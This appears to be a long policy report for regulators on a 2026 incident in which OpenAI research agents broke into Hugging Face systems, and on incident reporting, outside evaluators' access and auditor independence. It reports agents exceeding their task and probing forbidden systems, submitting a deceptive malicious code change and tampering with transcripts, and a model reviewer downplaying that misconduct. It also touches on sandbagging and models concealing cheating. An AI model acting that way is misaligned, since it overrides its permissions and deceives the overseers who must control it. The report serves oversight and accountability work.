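An incident can reveal a fault in the test, the agent, or both. A regulator needs to tell these apart because the remedies differ. Better isolation may be enough to fix a faulty test, but a fault in the agent could lead to the same behaviour wherever an opportunity arises.

OpenAI's technical report leans towards explaining the incident by its circumstances. It describes "an outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents coincided. The evidence about the tasks is strong. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release also accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

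OpenAI adds that its normal safeguards would have helped. In tests after the incident, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the scaffold and instructions of a public product. This is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself and calls them preliminary. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough at scale. It would cut a rate of 3% to 0.03%, which is still 300 cases in a million runs of that test.

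OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that spotting misconduct in one transcript is much easier than raising useful alarms across millions of them. Where misconduct is rare, most of a reviewer's flags may be false alarms, as in the earlier example.

The evidence against the agents comes from their reasoning and their training. Their reasoning described their actions as exceeding the task, and their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded these attempts. This suggests that the agents learned the behaviour, in which case it is unlikely to be confined to a single test.

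Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write his company's account, takes a milder view of the agents' conduct. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. This fits METR's finding that the agents were trying to get information about the scorer. That aim doesn't excuse their conduct, because they broke into the company to get the information.

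The faulty test gave the agents a motive and an opportunity, but it doesn't explain why so many went ahead after recognising that they shouldn't. OpenAI seems to accept part of this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which it published on the same day as the technical report, calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world. An outlier can still be a warning, because a rare combination of circumstances may reveal a tendency that would also appear in more ordinary ones. New tests with solvable tasks and normal safeguards could show whether the agents' behaviour here reflects such a tendency.

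### What the UN panel concluded

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the incident titled *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief treats the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings of one way people could lose control of AI, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended.

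The brief's main argument is that the effect of greater ability depends on why an agent fails. If the agent lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, greater ability should make the failure rarer. But if its actions consistently serve a goal that its user doesn't share, greater ability makes it better at pursuing that goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as placing the Hugging Face incident in the second category. The panel also found that several layers of protection failed at once, including monitoring and the response to alerts.

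The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Both points seem right. One incident shows that certain failures can occur together, but it is not enough to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. That people stopped these agents is also only weak evidence that they could stop more capable ones.

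The panel based its brief on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so an error or omission in OpenAI's account could have passed into METR's report and then into the brief. The brief therefore doesn't independently confirm the facts, but it does add the judgement of experts who don't work for either company.

### Using records of ordinary work

Usage records are logs of what agents do in everyday use. They include the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can supply the total number of runs, which incident reports lack. OpenAI's figures on how its staff use agents, discussed earlier, are one example. Some developers also publish the share of their own research or programming that AI "leads". Such figures can come from many real tasks, but they depend on who rated the tasks, what they counted and which records they chose.

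A developer may have its own model rate the work, but METR's experience suggests that this is risky. An agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-looking description. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second copy review the behaviour, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change. A model that plays down an agent's misconduct may also overrate an agent's contribution to a project.

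The definition of an incident affects the count just as much. METR's automated search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of about 50%. If a developer loosened its criteria this much between two reports, readers would see a large increase even if the agents' behavior had not changed. OpenAI avoided this problem when it reviewed old training runs, because it applied the same method to the whole of each run, which made the beginning and end comparable.

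The word "leads" is especially open to interpretation. Suppose AI leads 25 tasks that would each take a person an hour, and people lead 75 tasks that each take ten hours. AI has led 25% of the tasks but only about 3% of the work (25 hours out of 775). A developer could truthfully report either figure, so it should say which one it is using. It should also say whether an agent still "leads" a task if a person chose the method or had to step in halfway through to keep the task from failing.

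The choice of records can distort the result even when the definition is sound. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way will make almost any agent look like an intruder. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, and METR substantially revised its report. In ordinary work, people choose which jobs to give an agent and tend to avoid those it does badly, so a high success rate may partly reflect which jobs they chose.

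A regulator can deal with all three problems by setting a definition in writing and having outsiders rate a random sample of tasks. If they judge that AI led 60 of 200 tasks, the true share is probably between 24% and 37%. If the developer wants to change the definition, the outsiders can re-rate the same sample under the new one.

### What a usable incident report contains

The Hugging Face reports are unusually detailed, so they are a fair standard for judging others. They still leave gaps.

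| What the report should include | Why it matters | What the Hugging Face reports provide |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | Separate dates for the event, its discovery and its disclosure show how long agents went unnoticed | Detailed, including the earlier warnings |
| Configuration | Readers need to know which models ran, with what safeguards and budgets | The models and the missing safeguards, but not the exact number of agents |
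| Instructions given | They show whether anybody asked for the behaviour | A summary of the task rules |
| Preserved transcripts | Other people can check the account of the agents' reasons | METR had about 1,300, but OpenAI let it publish only 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning |
| Similar runs searched | Without this number, nobody can calculate a rate | OpenAI says it reviewed millions of runs, while METR studied mainly agents that had used the board |
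| Matters not examined | Readers may otherwise take silence for a clean result | METR lists them clearly |

Developers should preserve transcripts as soon as they suspect an incident, before repairing anything. OpenAI's rebuild of the software service on 6 July wiped the earlier message board, and METR saw only one transcript from before that date. The repair was sensible, but it limited what investigators could learn about how the behaviour began.

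### Who has to report, and how soon

The law does not require all of this information, and the deadlines vary.

| Place | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
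| California | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, from January 2027 |

It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face incident would trigger these duties. Küsters thinks it probably falls outside the EU's rules, because the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. That argument is stronger for the research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The falsified transcripts might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer.

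The deadlines also start only when a developer discovers or recognises an incident. OpenAI made its public disclosure a day after connecting its agents to the breach, so it would have met almost any deadline, although warnings had been accumulating since May. Regulators would learn more if developers also had to report near misses, such as an agent gaining administrator control of the system meant to contain it. OpenAI found evidence of this on 5 July, so a 72-hour rule for near misses would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

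## What evaluators need to see, and how they can get it

METR and Redwood Research could explain why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave them the agents' transcripts. Outside evaluators' access determines which claims they can check. Officials reading an outside evaluation should therefore find out what the evaluators saw, how long they had and who chose the material.

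### A ladder of access

A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or agent. The table lists six kinds of access it might get, roughly from easiest to hardest to obtain. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through its training.

| Access | Claim the evaluator can test | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Customers can get the agent to do X | Whether a refusal hides an ability, and anything about unreleased models |
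| The model with safeguards off | The model can do X, or fails at it despite serious efforts | Whether the safeguards would stop a real attacker |
| Its reasoning text | A failure was a refusal, an honest error or possibly deliberate | Anything the model did not write down |
| Unreleased models and training checkpoints | The company's most capable model can do X, or a behaviour appeared during training | What agents do in the company's everyday work |
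| Internal transcripts | Agents have done X unasked while working for the company | Runs that the company did not log or hand over |
| Documents and staff | The company's evidence supports its conclusions, and staff follow its procedures | Whatever the staff do not know or do not mention |

Evaluators can test the public product without anyone's permission, and other teams can repeat the test. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that usage limits may prevent evaluators from doing enough runs. The test also comes too late to stop the release of a dangerous model.

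Evaluators who want to know whether a model could do something dangerous need a version without safeguards. The developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, and switch off the filters that screen requests and answers. The results then apply to the model but not to the product, so evaluators also need the protected version to find out whether the safeguards work.

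The reasoning text helps evaluators interpret failures. If a model writes that it should decline the task, evaluators can learn little about its ability from the failure. A model that tries several methods and gets stuck is more likely to lack the ability. But models often leave cheating out of their written reasoning, so reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is weak evidence that the model didn't cheat.

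Evaluators need access to unreleased models because a company's staff may use a model for months before customers do, or use one that customers never get, such as the research model in the Hugging Face incident. Checkpoints let evaluators see when a behaviour appeared, which can help identify the training that caused it. If an unreleased model isn't ready in time, evaluators could test an earlier "proxy" that resembles it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the UK AI Security Institute's work, describes this option but says that how similar the proxy must be is an open scientific question.

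Internal transcripts are the best evidence of what agents do outside tests, provided evaluators choose the sample themselves.

Evaluators can also check a developer's claims by reviewing documents. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with the help of non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. The risk may still have been very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised in public, and that METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate.

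A developer can grant one of these kinds of access without the others. It might show an evaluator confidential documents but not an unreleased model, or the reverse, so "deep access" is too vague for an official to rely on.

### Looking inside the model

Evaluators could run all the model tests in the table by giving a model inputs and reading what it writes, which researchers call black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that this is not enough. Charnock and colleagues, who draw on that work, give two reasons. First, nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which ones the evaluator thinks of. Second, black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change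 its behaviour).

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for any informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, so its position is compatible with the view that some audits require deeper access. But its claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice now looks too optimistic, because a model that detects a test may behave differently in use.

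Looking inside the model can help with this problem. White-box access lets evaluators read and change the model's internal signals and retrain it as they choose. For example, they can search for internal patterns linked to lying, or bring out abilities that questions alone would miss. Grey-box access is more limited. It might let evaluators train the model further on their own examples, or see the probability it assigns to each possible next word, which makes estimates of its ability more precise. The training check for sandbagging described earlier requires at least grey-box access.

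Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of model access with the information that comes with them, and propose three access levels.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
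| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

The information covers training data, the product's set-up, the developer's own test results and its safeguards. At AL1, a developer might only confirm that it ran certain tests, while at AL3 it would hand over the full reports and transcripts.

The levels are useful shorthand, but AL1 covers a wide range. Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only models, raw reasoning text and training checkpoints as black-box access, so one AL1 evaluator might have all three while another can only send questions to a model with its filters on. An official should ask for a list of what the evaluators had access to, as well as the level.

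Models with published weights are an exception, because anyone can download them and examine their internals. METR has evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement. But outsiders still don't get the developer's training records or internal transcripts.

### Time, computing power and engineers

An evaluator may learn less from four days of full access to a model than from a month of moderate access. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

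Suppose one run of a long task takes two working days and the developer allows five runs at once. An evaluator can complete 10 runs in one working week and 50 in four weeks. If every run fails, the highest success rate compatible with the result is 26% after one week but about 6% after four. Extra time also lets evaluators repair faulty tasks and design new ones for the model they are testing. But the developer has to pay staff to support a longer test and may have to delay the release.

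Evaluators need enough computing power to run the agent with a generous token budget and to have software read its transcripts. On 14 October 2026, METR proposed access to transcripts, checkpoints and about 400 million input tokens a minute. (Input tokens are those a model reads rather than writes.) If a developer had a million transcripts averaging a million tokens each, a model could read them all in about 42 hours at that rate. At a hundredth of the rate, it would take nearly six months, and the developer might have replaced the agents by then.

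Evaluators also need help from engineers who know the model. Without OpenAI's help, an outside team might have taken GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, described earlier, as the limit of its ability. But if the developer's engineers set up every run, they could influence the result. Evaluators should therefore record each change the engineers suggest and report scores with and without it.

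Finally, the tested version of the model should stay available afterwards. Charnock and colleagues note that other teams need stable access to repeat a result, and that such access makes it harder for a developer to publicise only its best runs.

### METR's pilot with four companies

Evaluators' terms of access have improved considerably since 2023. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement and without the access needed for a proper evaluation. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says people should not consider METR to have audited either model.

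In its pilot of February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside four companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains the terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each supplied the same two things:

- access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the raw reasoning text
- non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going.

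METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on the industry, which the companies had no right to approve or block. The companies got a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The pilot assessment covered companies rather than single products, and METR designed it to be repeated regularly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that this is a much more promising way to assess the risk from misbehaving agents than checking one model just before release. That seems right, because a company's own agents can do harm long before any release. METR also says the pilot was broad and deep enough for it to state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

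METR acknowledged that a company could leave the pilot without outsiders knowing, at any point before it approved the disclosure of its information. This creates the same problem as a demonstration with hidden failures. If five companies had joined and the one with the worst safeguards had left, the public report would have described only the other four and made the industry look safer than it was. There is no sign that this happened, but readers can't rule it out. METR could make any withdrawal visible next time by announcing the participants at the start.

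Companies could also remove or anonymise facts about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the removed material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it took out some interesting supporting details without saying where.

METR also admits to some restraint, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but an official should not take a lack of criticism of a particular company as approval.

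METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its list of updates showed no second round by late November, but the list is not complete.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The next step was to use embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that this access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues.

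Embedded evaluators can follow up on what they find. If a document mentions an alert, they can look it up, read the transcript that triggered it and talk to the person who closed the case. An evaluator with a fixed set of files has to request each of these and may not know they exist.

It is too early to judge what the arrangement has produced. METR published two reports on Anthropic in November, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators. The reports are still a good example of what access to internal records can add. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. It also compared the public version of the company's August risk report with a private one.

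METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Nobody could have established this from the public report alone. But Anthropic's redactions stopped METR from publishing its more detailed estimates, so other researchers cannot fully check METR's work. McCandlish conceded this, but argued that explaining exactly what had caused the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster.

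The safety part of that argument deserves some weight. It is a good reason to withhold the details from the public but a weak one for withholding them from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. An official who has to rely on METR's finding should ask to see the unredacted version.

### What the European Commission can demand

All the access described so far was voluntary, but the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to require it. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests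 to a model, or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A few days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic were briefing the Commission voluntarily. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said both had told the Commission about their agents' attacks on other companies before the news became public.

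By mid-October, the Office had sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office sent them because it thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

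The AI Act's Scientific Panel helped write the questions. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026 to serve in a personal capacity. They advise on enforcement and can alert the Office to systemic risks, and they held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the requests asked about all instances in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. The question about all instances is the most valuable because outsiders otherwise hear only about disclosed incidents.

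These requests use the weaker of the two powers. They can establish what a company knows and will put in writing under threat of a fine, but the answers are still the company's own account. To find out what a model can do, the Office would have to evaluate it. The Commission's report of 25 November mentions first enforcement actions but does not describe any model evaluation or the companies' answers.

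The powers may also fail to cover the models that matter most. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach because of the testing exemption mentioned earlier. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as replying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Office could not ask about a test or inspect an unreleased model until containment had failed, however dangerous the model was. Voluntary arrangements such as METR's will therefore remain important even in Europe, unless a court reads the Act more broadly or legislators change it.

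### Security, secrets, privacy and cost

Developers have good reasons to be careful about whom they give access to. A helpful-only model could assist a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues add that someone who can see the model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and that evaluators who work for several companies could pass know-how from one to another, even unintentionally.

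Outside evaluators can also be insecure or lose control of agents. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to public models, and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Punto Informatico reports that the recent loss-of-control incidents Virkkunen listed included some at independent organisations that evaluate models. An evaluator that asks for a model without safeguards should therefore have to show that its test environment can contain it.

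Most of these concerns have workable solutions. Evaluators can query a model through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They can read the most sensitive documents on site, using temporary accounts that expire automatically and give access only to what their task requires, with a log of every file they open. Other industries use such measures routinely, and AI companies have begun to. The Hugging Face investigators worked at OpenAI's offices. METR staff have spent three weeks testing internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, three weeks doing the same at OpenAI.

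Privacy is a bigger obstacle for transcripts than for models, because transcripts may contain customers' messages. A developer can remove names and account details, or let the evaluator's software search the records on the developer's own computers and release only the results. But removing too much could hide evidence. For example, if an agent lied to a customer, evaluators need to read what the customer asked.

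The more technical solutions, such as secure enclaves, are not ready for every use. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can process data without revealing it to the people running the computation. In principle, evaluators could use one to test a model without seeing its weights. Charnock and colleagues say such tools need to become more efficient on large computations, and that secure enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

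These safeguards take staff time, and few people have experience setting them up. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with evaluators and use shared standards instead of negotiating each test from scratch. They think the security and staffing problems can probably be solved, but they favour wider access, and nobody has tested their view with white-box access to the most capable models. Their view is most convincing for documents, interviews and extra time, because none of these requires giving anyone the ability to alter a model.

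Confidentiality should also protect the evaluators. If a developer records their test questions, it could train its next model on them, which would make the test worthless. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends guarantees that the developer will not log the tests. This conflicts with the security measures above, since a log of everything an evaluator does would include the test questions. One solution is to let the developer record who connected, when and to which system, while an independent party keeps the contents of the sessions and opens them only if someone suspects misuse.

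### Why access is not yet evidence

Several companies promised outside evaluators more access in September 2026. Such promises are easy to mistake for results, a mistake the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns against. Access gives evaluators permission to look, but it produces evidence about an agent only once they have examined suitable material with a sound method and reported what they found.

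Evaluators with employee-level access to an AI company may not have time to examine much of it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomes METR's arrangement but doubts that six people can audit a whole AI laboratory. He argues that they will face as much paperwork as Anthropic's employees and will also have to design their own tests. He recommends treating the arrangement as a pilot. His objection is reasonable against any claim that the six have checked everything, but they could still investigate two or three well-chosen questions thoroughly.

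The tests may also be weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, said that results become more variable as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system, and then to testing several agents working together. More access does not solve either problem by itself, but evaluators who can see how a company uses its agents are better able to design realistic tests.

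An official can ask evaluators to state, for each conclusion, which records they examined, who selected those records, how they searched them and what finding would have changed their minds. Suppose evaluators report that they had full access to a company's million internal transcripts and found no serious misconduct. If they read 299 transcripts chosen at random and found none, the share with serious misconduct is probably below 1%, which could still mean as many as 10,000 transcripts. They could truthfully claim full access even if they had read only ten.

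## Who may audit, who pays and what gets published

Evaluators with excellent access may still be lenient with a company that pays them, does other business with them or decides whether to invite them back. In late 2026, the leading AI companies chose their own outside evaluators and could usually remove material from the reports. An official who receives an audit should therefore ask who selected the auditor, who paid for the audit and who had final control over the text.

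### Testing a model and auditing a company

A test measures what a model or agent does under particular conditions, while an audit checks whether a developer's claims are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. Suppose a developer claims to monitor all the agents its staff use and to investigate every serious alert. Testing the model can't confirm this, so an auditor would need a list of the agents from someone outside the monitoring team, a random sample of alerts, and records of what staff did about each one.

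Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. It adds that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluations, but the facts support the argument, since most of the agents in the incident ran on an unreleased research model.

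*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine a company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. The hardware matters because computing power that nobody can account for may have gone into an undisclosed model. Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or the non-profit research lab Transluce, which would all benefit from more demand for audits.

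### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an audit can give. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), distinct from the three access levels (AL1 to AL3) in the previous section. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. The last column gives their view as of January 2026.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Estimated cost | When feasible |
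|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing logs, unredacted safety documents, interviews in several departments | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3 (high) | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
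| AAL-4 (very high) | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

At AAL-1, auditors examine one system and take much of what the company tells them on trust. After three weeks, they might report that they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They would probably miss abilities that require sophisticated elicitation, and they can say little about the rest of the company. Some evaluators get less than three weeks. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, although OpenAI had agreed to five.

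AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's internal tests, compare its written policies with what staff say happens, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers get. They could then conclude that the company followed its own release rules for a particular model. These checks should catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they would not catch a well-hidden training run, because auditors at this level assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

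An AAL-3 audit covers everything the company does. Auditors watch the company for years, and someone other than the company must pay for their work. The auditors might conclude that the company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who thinks the company would take any opportunity to cheat still wouldn't rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high.

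AAL-4 audits are meant to detect deliberate deception, even by a company with great resources. Several independent teams would inspect buildings without warning, test samples of hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. These audits would be rigorous enough to check an agreement between the United States and China, but they could still miss a completely new method of evasion.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's embedded team at Anthropic seems to have much of the access that AAL-2 requires. If anyone claims AAL-3 today, an official should ask whether the company could refuse the auditors anything.

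### How auditors lose their independence

The best-known warning comes from accountancy, where Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the firm ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Making the fee independent of the findings would not solve this because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, auditors may still believe that a favourable report will bring them more work or continued access.

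Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, a 15% limit would exclude auditors with annual fees below about $6.7 million, and a 10% limit would exclude those below $10 million. Small specialist groups could fail this test even if they are honest. Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier AI companies.

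Auditors who own shares in a company may lose money if they report bad news about it. Many AI experts own such shares, and former employees of private companies may find them hard to sell. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A possible takeover of the auditor by the company creates a similar conflict. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly said no, which is reassuring, but owners who might get another such offer have a reason to stay on good terms with the bidder.

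An auditor may also hope for a job at the company, or have recently left one there. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which people can't move between auditing the company and working for it. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Long periods would exclude many of the few people who can do the work, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor from elsewhere.

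### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide strong evidence that payment and selection affect auditors. Industrial plants there had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with a different system. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system, in which auditors were allocated at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians remeasured some of the chimneys to check the auditors' readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

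Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when 59% actually did. At least 52 of every 93 plants with a clean report (56%) were therefore breaking the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The 80% figure does not carry over to AI. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed. Measuring a chimney's smoke again is also much easier than repeating a judgement about a company's safety. The law required the plants to accept an audit, whereas an AI company in a voluntary scheme can stop inviting an auditor it dislikes. But the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors is at least as strong in AI, because an AI auditor who loses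 one client has few other potential clients.

A regulator could copy much of the design. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies in 2025. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. Even a $10 million contribution would pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits a year at the estimated price. A second auditor with the same access could redo part of each audit in place of the repeat measurements.

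### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on good relations with them. NPR reports that it gets some free use of their products and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at those companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties are a good reason not to make METR the only auditor, but they don't show that its findings are wrong. Its November finding that Anthropic's public risk report understated the pace of development was unfavorable to the company.

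METR's terms at Anthropic are fairly strong. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits.

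Other evaluators have weaker rights at Anthropic. The company is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. An official who hears that "independent evaluators" have examined Anthropic should ask which tier they were in.

Accenture, a consulting company, was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work. The two were already business partners, since they had announced a partnership in December 2025 that included a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR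 reports that their press releases about the evaluation did not mention this relationship as a potential conflict.

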